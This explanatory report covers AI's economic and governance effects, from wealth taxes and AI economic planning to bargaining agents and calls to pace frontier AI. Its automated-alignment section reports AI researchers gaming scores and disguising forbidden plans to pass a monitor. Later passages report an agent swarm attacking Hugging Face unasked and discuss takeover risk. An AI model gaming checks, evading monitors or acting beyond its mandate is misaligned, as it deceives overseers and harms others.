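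In April 2026 OpenAI published its own proposals in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which says the world must rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. According to QOSHE's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a repost of a Fortune article, critics call the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI also has a stake in how governments tax AI.

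The table compares these ideas with Carvalho's preferred tool, competition policy. The last two columns follow from what each measure requires.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | When it would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Competition policy (Carvalho) | Competition authorities and courts, with new laws where the existing ones are too weak | Before AI companies have bought up other industries |
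| Tax on the largest fortunes (Basu) | National legislatures | At any time, but more easily before the owners gain more influence |
| Limit on anyone's share of world wealth (Basu) | Most of the large economies, acting together | Before any owner can defy them |
| New tax system and working hours (OpenAI) | Legislatures, and employers for some changes to working hours | In preparation for superintelligence |

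Competition policy is the easiest to start because authorities can use powers they already have. It can keep prices low and limit the owners' influence, but it does not provide an income to people without work.

Basu's tax would provide that income, but it faces practical problems. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax counts as one. Rich people can also leave to avoid the tax. Carvalho notes that France sharply raised its top income tax rate in 2013, lost many high earners, collected little extra money and abandoned the policy the following year.

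The tax may also do little to limit the owners' power. If AGI made a fortune grow by 20 percent a year, a yearly tax of 2 percent would still let it grow by almost 18 percent. In an economy growing by 5 percent, the owner's share would keep rising. Holding that share steady would take a tax of about 12.5 percent a year, or more if the owner also saved from other income. Basu's limit on wealth addresses this problem directly, but a country that imposed it alone would give its richest residents a strong reason to leave.

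Nobody knows how soon any of this will be necessary. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines US policy under several scenarios that combine faster growth with different amounts of inequality and job loss. A government that acts too early may tax an industry heavily to address a problem that never occurs. If it waits for clear evidence, the people who need help may already have lost the bargaining power to demand it.

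Governments could pass a tax now that takes effect only if wages fall below a set share of national income. They could also have a public fund buy shares in AI companies while workers still pay most of the taxes. Citizens would then own a share of the gains, and a later government that wanted to take that share away would have to seize property rather than simply cut a payment from the budget.

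## AI agents that plan or bargain in place of governments

Taxes, limits on wealth and competition policy all require government action. Some writers instead imagine AI doing part of a government's work. An AI planner could decide what a whole economy produces, as Soviet ministries tried to do. Or every person could have an AI agent that bargains with other people's agents over noise, traffic and new buildings, so officials would need to write fewer rules. Economists debated both ideas long before anyone could try them.

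### What prices do

The argument about planning began in Vienna after the First World War. As the economist Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Otto Neurath claimed that central planning had proved feasible during the war and that money would become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that without private ownership, capital goods (the machines, materials and land used to make other things) would have no real prices, so a planner could not tell a sensible project from a wasteful one.

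Suppose a planner can build a bridge in two ways. The first needs 40 more tonnes of steel, and the second needs 5,000 more hours of skilled labour. Engineers can confirm that both bridges would stand, but not which is more wasteful, because that depends on what else people could do with the steel and the hours. If steel costs $1,000 a tonne and labour $20 an hour, the extra steel costs $40,000 and the extra labour $100,000, so the first bridge is cheaper. These prices reflect the value of other uses because other firms bid for the same steel and workers according to what they expect to earn. If the state owns every steelworks and factory, nobody bids, and the planner has to make up the prices.

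In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of steel when stocks ran short and lowering it when they piled up. He later thought computers would make this easier, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that a central planning board would never have the data it needed. Much of the knowledge that matters is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a half-empty journey or which warehouse has spare stock. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words, as they do when riding a bicycle. In Hayek's account, prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine fails, tin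 becomes more expensive, and manufacturers on other continents use less of it without hearing about the mine.

Governments made few serious attempts to test Lange's hopes for computers. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a national network to the Soviet authorities, who balked at a cost equivalent to over a trillion dollars today. Chile's socialist government tried a version with telex machines in 1971, but a coup ended it in 1973.

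Lack of knowledge is now a bigger obstacle to economic planning than lack of computing power. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which defends automated planning, calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid" because a planner would not know what to compute. But Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Mises nor Hayek proved planning impossible in principle. If he is right, whether AI could plan an economy depends partly on how much of people's knowledge it can acquire.

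### Whether AI changes the argument

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that others can copy, and it lets a central office process far more data at once.

A café in a chain does better if its manager learns what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only she can hold that knowledge, the chain earns more if she owns the café. Ownership gives her more reason to learn, because she would keep both the shop and her knowledge if she fell out with headquarters. But if AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own the café, use her knowledge and coordinate the café with the other branches.

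Their model also gives a condition under which central ownership is sure to be better:

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. α is the share of that effort's value, before any coordination gain, that she could produce without headquarters. With ten cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can process information from only five cafés, λ must exceed about 2.5 to guarantee an advantage for central ownership. If headquarters can process information from all ten, λ only has to exceed about 1.24.

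Retail chains have used technology to move decisions from shops to head office. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40 percent. Technology explains only part of this growth, which had other causes such as the chains' power to demand low prices from suppliers.

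Walmart is also weaker evidence for planning a whole economy than it looks, because it plans inside a market. It knows what a lorry or an hour of work costs because other companies want them too. If one planner ran every company, those prices would disappear and Mises's problem would return. AI could therefore make companies much larger without making a planned economy workable. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb similarly doubts the "leap" from a model of firms to conclusions about socialism.

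He also argues that AI could spread decisions out. A café chain's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, such as how to market the chain and deal with suppliers. If AI gave an independent café owner the same skills, she might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but expect headquarters to keep its advantage where branches depend heavily on one another.

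Cosmos Institute disputes the idea that AI can capture tacit knowledge at all. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. Any recording of their meeting would be incomplete and would reflect somebody's choice of what to record. The essay concedes that self-driving cars have learned a skill once thought to depend on tacit knowledge, but maintains that reading people is a different kind of skill. That distinction may not last, since AI has already proved more persuasive than champion debaters, though persuading people is not the same as judging whether a borrower is honest.

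The essay's better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Its co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, over the objections of the rest of the company. People discovered they wanted one only after it went on sale, so Sony could not have found this demand by collecting more data about their existing wishes.

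An AI planner could also launch products to see what happens. But if it were the only planner, it alone would choose which experiments to run, whereas a market lets thousands of people bet their own money against the prevailing opinion. The planner could imitate this by giving many independent agents their own budgets and shutting down the ones that failed, but that would rebuild a large part of the market.

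People also change what they report when a planner will act on it. A factory manager who can make 100 units may report 80 to get an easier target. AI could catch him by checking the factory's electricity use, but it would have no similar record to check when an engineer keeps a good idea to herself. A planner might also reduce the knowledge it relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who study their own situation also add to everyone's general knowledge. When AI advises them, they study less, and this shared knowledge can shrink. Nobody has yet measured this effect across an economy.

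Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy. The planner did much better, with an average welfare loss of 0.10, against 0.27 for the better market. But he explains that the design favoured the planner, which, unlike the firms, could use a table of what each industry needs from the others. There were 140 firms for 150 sectors, and about 41 percent of sectors in a typical run had no firm. The simulation also assumed that the planner would never violate anyone's rights. He concludes that the result does not establish that planning works better in real economies.

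Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe the AI they have in mind. Amodei himself doubts that AI could run an economy, or that governments should let it. The second doubt would remain even if AI became capable of it. Kiesling points out that people would still have to tell the planner what to value, as they did with the simulated tax planner. AIER, a free-market research institute, expects people to bias the programming in their own favour. Somebody who disagrees with official priorities can still buy something else in a market, but under a single planner she would have to persuade whoever controls its objective.

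### Coase and the late-night venue

The case for bargaining starts from a 1960 argument by the economist Ronald Coase. When one person's activity harmed another, economists usually recommended a tax or a ban. Coase observed that the two people could also make a deal. If it is clear who has the right to act or to forbid the act, and bargaining costs nothing, they will agree on whatever is worth most to them together, whoever holds the right at the start. Coase recognized that real bargaining has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding, negotiating and enforcing an agreement. These costs prevent many worthwhile deals.

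Suppose a music venue gains 300 a week by staying open late, while forty neighbours each lose sleep and quiet worth 10. The neighbours lose 400 in total, so closing early would bring a net gain of 100 a week.

If the venue has the right to open late, the neighbours can pay it to close earlier. The venue will accept anything above 300 and the neighbours would pay up to 400, so a deal would produce a gain of 100. But if bargaining costs each of the 40 neighbours 5 in time and legal fees, the total is 200, and the venue stays open late. If AI agents bargain for 0.10 per neighbour, the total is 4 and the deal goes through. The deal is worth making as long as bargaining costs less than 2.50 per neighbour.

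If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the venue would have to pay them at least 400 to stay open late. Staying open late is worth only 300 to the venue, so it closes early and nobody pays.

The table compares each result with closing early free of charge, and assumes that the neighbours pay 8.75 each when they make a deal.

| Who holds the right | Bargaining cost per neighbour | Result | Venue | Each neighbour | Everyone together |
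|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | 5 | Opens late | +300 | −10 | −100 |
| Venue | 0.10 | Closes early | +350 | −8.85 | −4 |
| Neighbours | 5 or 0.10 | Closes early | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If bargaining is easy, the venue closes early under either law, but the law decides who bears the cost. The neighbours pay 350 a week for their sleep if the law allows the noise, and nothing if it doesn't.

### Krier's bargaining agents

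Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, wants to make such deals routine. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay Krier wrote in a personal capacity, starts from Hayek's point that officials lack local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to bring that knowledge to the centre, but Krier would leave it with individuals and give each of them an agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others instantly.

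For example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma could ask operators of diesel lorries for a higher fee to use the family's street. A delivery company's agent would pay the fee or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach hospital, everyone's agents would waive the fee. A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would have to pay the residents a price they accepted, and would build only if the site was worth that much. Instead of a sugar tax on everyone, a health insurer could offer a discount to customers who let their agents discourage sugary purchases.

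Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, writes that AI is "collapsing" transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean singularity*, also expect agents to reduce these costs sharply, but note that companies will choose how to design the agents and make money from them. A resident whose agent is supplied by the delivery company's business partner might not get the best price for clean air.

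Krier would keep the state to define property rights, enforce contracts and prevent violence, and he accepts that nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen. But he wants the state to stop settling every local conflict with a general rule.

### What cheap bargaining leaves to the law

Somebody has to decide who holds each right before the agents can trade it. Krier calls this a constitutional choice. He would start from the rights that courts have established over centuries and leave any changes to them to democratic politics.

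The choice also affects behaviour. If venues have the right to open late, a café that would earn nothing from late hours can announce that it will open anyway and wait for the neighbours to pay. High bargaining costs used to make such threats pointless. One of Krier's readers comments that some friction is useful because the effort people make shows how much they care. An objection that takes an evening at a council meeting is more convincing than one that an agent files in a second.

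Wealth can change the outcome as well as the payments. Suppose the neighbours are poor and can afford only 6 each. If the venue holds the right, they can raise only 240, which is less than its 300, so it opens late. If the neighbours hold the right and still want 10 each to give it up, the venue would have to pay 400, so it closes. The noise and the people are the same in both cases, so Coase's conclusion that the starting right does not affect the outcome no longer holds. Krier acknowledges this, and adds that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

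To remedy inequality, he suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent or a budget of computing power, and that some questions could go to a vote in which each person counts equally. He expects agents to become as widely available as phones, pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a rich person could let an agent use far more computing power to prepare for a negotiation. A reader quoted on Cosmos Institute's site fears that the owners of stronger agents could cheat the payment system and bribe the people who enforce it.

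Whether to settle the matter by payment or by vote is also a political decision. If late opening were worth 500 to the venue, it could compensate all forty neighbours and still gain, but it would lose a vote by forty to one. The agents can carry out either procedure, but somebody must decide which one applies to noise, and whether the venue's customers and staff take part, since the venue's profit does not include everything they gain from late opening.

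A deal is worth little if one side can ignore it. Agents could hold the neighbours' money until sensors confirm that the music has stopped, which would make small contracts much cheaper to enforce. If the owner disputes the readings, the parties still need a court. Krier also discusses a harder case, in which the state is a party and no court can hold it to its promise. Bargains between states over AI have the same weakness. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking a promise more embarrassing and so less attractive.

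### Holdouts and private information

Suppose now that the neighbours have the right to quiet, and that late opening is worth 500 to the venue. Opening late is worth 100 overall, but the venue needs all forty signatures. If 39 neighbours accept 10 each, the last one can demand up to 110, because the venue still gains from the deal at any price below that. If several neighbours wait to be last, there may be no deal. If the venue instead has the right to open late, the neighbours face a collective action problem over who pays for the quiet.

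Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with holdouts. Each resident privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the venue a single offer at one common price. He argues that residents would have little reason to exaggerate, because a higher figure might prevent a deal and would not raise their own payment.

This works if the neighbours are alike, but they may not be. Suppose 39 of them lose 10 each and one, who has a newborn baby, loses 40. They lose 430 in total, so late opening is still worth 70 overall. If the club had to pay every neighbour the same amount, satisfying the parent would take 40 each, or 1,600 in total, which is far more than the club can pay. The club could instead pay the parent 40 and everyone else 10. But if neighbours who report larger losses are paid more, the others have a reason to claim that they lose 40 too.

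Krier also proposes a fee that rises with the price each person claims. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also charge people more when their real losses are larger. At 10 percent, the parent would pay 4 and everyone else would pay 1. Another safeguard he proposes would make residents who block a project compensate the wider public for its loss. This might be fair, but it takes away part of the residents' original right, so a legislature would have to approve it.

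These difficulties have a common source, which is that only the residents know how much the noise bothers them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this kind of problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item. It assumes the following:

- Each knows what the item is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other.
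- One side's value reveals nothing about the other's.
- Each value could lie anywhere within a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Both care only about their expected gain in money terms.

Under these conditions, if the buyer and seller can both lie or refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money, no procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

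Suppose a buyer values quiet at 60 and a seller would accept 50 for it. If the price depends on what they say, the buyer gains by claiming less than 60 and the seller by claiming more than 50, so they may fail to agree. A procedure could make honesty the best policy for both by charging the buyer the seller's figure, 50, and paying the seller the buyer's figure, 60. Neither could then improve the price by lying, but someone else would have to supply the difference of 10.

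If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. About 44 percent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the deals that would have gained the least, so the two sides lose only about 16 percent of the possible gains.

More intelligence does not remove this limit, because the theorem covers every possible procedure. That includes bargaining through an AI intermediary that both sides trust, which one commenter on Forethought's newsletter hopes for. Such an intermediary would help if the two sides feared only that their information would leak, but each side could still lie to it to get a better price.

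Private information does not always block a deal. If everyone knows that quiet is worth at least 350 to the neighbours as a group and that late opening is worth at most 320 to the venue, a price of 335 suits both sides. Private information also matters less when many buyers and sellers trade nearly the same thing, because anyone who bluffs can lose the deal to a competitor. Krier's scheme should therefore work better for delivery lorries that can choose among many streets than for one venue and its neighbours.

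### Agents that can prove or promise

AI agents might also change the conditions by proving private information. A venue's agent could use its sales records to prove that late hours earn 300, perhaps with a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it. If such proofs were easy, few neighbours would believe a venue that claimed to earn 380 but refused to prove it.

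Proof works best where records exist. The neighbours' agents could prove what their owners have told them, but not how badly the owners sleep. A resident who expected to be paid could falsely complain about the music for months until his own agent believed him. Honesty also conflicts with loyalty. Krier wants each agent to be a "tireless, personal advocate", but a client who would accept half the price does not want his advocate to volunteer that.

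Agents could also commit credibly, for example by showing the other side that their code will accept any fair offer. But the same ability lets them make threats. If a deal is worth 100 and each side's agent has irrevocably committed to demand 80, no deal is possible.

Commitment is more useful if residents make it before they know which disputes they will face. They could join the system at that point and agree to accept its results even when they lose. The theorem assumes that each side can walk away after learning what it stands to gain or lose. If neither side can, a procedure can reach every worthwhile deal without outside money and still give people a reason to be honest. A resident who loses one dispute after another will want to leave, so somebody needs the authority to keep him in. Town councils already use such authority when they tax residents for a park they voted against.

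## Leaving the problems of advanced AI to later AI

Nobody has the authority to hold the companies and governments building advanced AI to a bargain they regret, the way a town council can hold its residents to one. This makes it hard to deal in advance with the problems the technology will bring, such as new weapons, or surveillance that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. Some people would therefore leave these problems to a superintelligence.

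In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought examine the argument for leaving the problems of advanced AI to later AI. According to this argument, if superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and nothing else that people prepared will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems, so alignment is the only problem worth working on now.

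They accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, since both will probably come late, though they want at least a few people to become experts in them. Waiting does little harm here, unlike with climate change, where emissions accumulate in the meantime.

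They think postponing fails in many other cases, partly because people will not speed up along with the technology. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they illustrate the problem by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and far riskier course. AI advisers could help a president in that position, but he would still think at human speed.

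### Problems that cannot wait

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to deal with them. For example, a company head or a general might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A more capable AI might later be able to work out how to restore democracy, but it would belong to the people who had seized power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier when AI helps people who already have some power.

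Governments can sometimes delay the problem instead. For example, they could agree now that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without broad consent, and use superintelligence later to work out fair rules. This works only if they reach the first agreement early.

Early rules can also last a long time. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones countries build later. The last major agreement in space law has stood for nearly 60 years with almost no changes, so a new one written for today's small space industry might still apply when companies mine asteroids on a huge scale.

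Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Terms of office cause a similar delay. An American president who takes office in January 2029 will normally serve until January 2033, however much AI changes in between. Voters who want a responsible person in charge during those years have to choose one in 2028.

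Finally, people have to decide early who will get advice from AI and what kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Removing such obstacles and building trust both take time. Politicians can already consult impartial experts, but they often pick advisers who are loyal or share their ideology. A superintelligent adviser could also flatter them, or help them with schemes that benefit only them. Its developers need to decide beforehand what it should do if, for example, it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional.

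This last problem makes the argument for postponing incomplete. If the "people" who "can use it to solve the other problems" are a handful of executives, alignment alone gives everyone else little reason to expect a good result.

### A bargain before anyone has won

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise that whichever does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it.

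This preference makes sense if returns diminish, with the first part of a country's share providing safety and prosperity and each further part adding less. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, where 1 stands for everything. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.2 × 1, or 0.20. The favourite gains from the deal too, because a guaranteed 80 percent is worth about 0.89 and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.80.

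Once the favourite has won, it holds everything, which is worth 1. Keeping its promise would reduce that to 0.89, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. A winner that cares only about its own share therefore has no reason to keep the promise.

The terms also get worse for the weaker side as the likely winner becomes clearer. The table shows which deals both sides would prefer over continuing the race, under the same square-root assumption.

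| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share the stronger side would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The calculation depends on what leaders want. A leader who values domination for its own sake might value full control more than five times as much as a one-fifth share, and would then choose the gamble.

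The winner would also have to keep the promise when no court or army could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible is very challenging, and hope AI can help. It would be safer to also make sure that no country can win everything. They propose a similar measure among democracies, spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across several countries.

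The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that control, those people will try harder to prevent limits on it.

### If alignment fails

Most of these preparations, such as rules for asteroids and AI advisers, matter only if people keep control of AI. Nobody has yet shown how to align a system far more capable than humans. An obvious objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse is that they assume too readily that alignment is achievable, and give too little weight to not building superintelligence at all.

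How far this undermines their case depends on the odds of a takeover. Someone who puts those odds at 1 percent expects other preparations to matter in 99 cases out of 100. At 60 percent, the preparations matter in 40 cases out of 100, so they are worth about 0.4 times as much, and at 90 percent about a tenth as much. Preventing a takeover becomes more urgent as the odds rise, but the other work keeps some value unless a takeover is almost certain. The objection is stronger if the only way to prevent a takeover is not to build superintelligence, because preparing for life with it would then be pointless.

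MacAskill and Moorhouse call the risk of takeover hugely important and would welcome a slower intelligence explosion. They suggest three ways to get one:

- A leading power, such as the United States with its allies, could build a comfortable lead and use it to slow down during the period of fastest change. It might keep the lead by credibly promising to share power and benefits with the others.
- Governments could require tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model. This would probably take an international agreement, since it could otherwise favour countries without such rules.
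- Developers could start the explosion earlier and spread it over more time. If they improve their software now, fewer easy improvements will be left when AI starts doing the research.

None of the three suggestions involves stopping development. The third is risky because nobody knows how capable AI must be before it can drive its own improvement. Developers who speed up to make the intelligence explosion more gradual might trigger it by accident.

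### Automated alignment research

Those who argue for leaving problems to later AI say alignment is the one problem people must solve first. But AI companies hope to hand much of that work to AI too. If each generation of AI could align the next, people might need to align only the early systems.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea at Anthropic in August. They built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief).

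For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five AI researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other researchers' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
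4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and share the result.

The score combined three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each one, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A model that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a score of zero. The program also disqualified models that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

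| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks the AI researchers were trying to improve | Scores rose for all ten failures |
| A benchmark they did not know about | The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains held |
| Simulated conversations that try to provoke bad behaviour | The model behaved better for almost every failure |
| The best ideas from 28 human researchers | The AI researchers' best method did better on all seven failures compared |

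The human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The AI researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no difference. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck.

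The improvements were also partial. In separate runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

The test most relevant to postponing these problems had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. Training that version took only about 2,400 examples.

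Chen and colleagues found that their AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports as a success, but Chen and colleagues warn that the AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection.

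Anthropic calls the findings "early positive signals". Its blog version has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the evidence better supports the narrower title. The AI researchers can improve only what somebody has learned to measure, and new kinds of failure have no benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after days of independent work, too slowly to study through hundreds of half-hour attempts. The team did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed people on a more open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

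*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why success on measurable problems may not carry over. Parts of alignment research are "fuzzy", meaning that people cannot easily tell whether the work is right. Suppose an AI writes a persuasive case that its successor is safe, and neither it nor the human reviewers notice a basic error. The company would then release a dangerous model, fully confident that it was safe. This could happen even if the AI were honestly trying to help.

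People therefore still have several decisions to make. In the Anthropic study, they chose the ten failures, the benchmarks and how much loss of ability would disqualify a model. Fixing one failure sometimes makes another worse, and people must decide what to do when that happens. Whether a model that scores 72 percent is safe enough to release also depends on what it will be used for and who would be harmed.

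### The 2026 dispute over pace

Whether people have time for these decisions depends on how fast AI improves. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request, points out that they asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

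Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted help from Washington. Many of their leaders thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no company could slow down alone without falling behind. This is the same collective action problem that countries face over emissions, made harder because a company can train a model in secret.

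The government had already slowed some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But companies can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow research.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds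 of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it to improve alignment. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
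- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support for legal reasons, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

An extra year or two could be enough for a lot of alignment research, since the Anthropic experiments took days. But that is a short time to negotiate a treaty, so the third step would have to begin well before the danger is clear.

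### Support and opposition

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse but do little about AI that improves itself inside a company. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

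Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Trump did support weaker measures. Later in September, his administration agreed to set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal and external reviews of their technology.

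Amodei's position on China makes the third step harder. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he wants China to cooperate on safety, but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models. The square-root calculation implies that a country whose chance of winning falls from 20 to 5 percent would accept a much smaller share. But it would also have less reason to trust the winner to honour the deal, and it could refuse and try to catch up in secret.

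The companies calling for a slowdown also have money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion. A limit on progress could protect today's leaders from competitors. That is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the limit, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

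### Speed limits and the warning against a handover

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned his proposals into principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also impose "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier of AI more generally. He still opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

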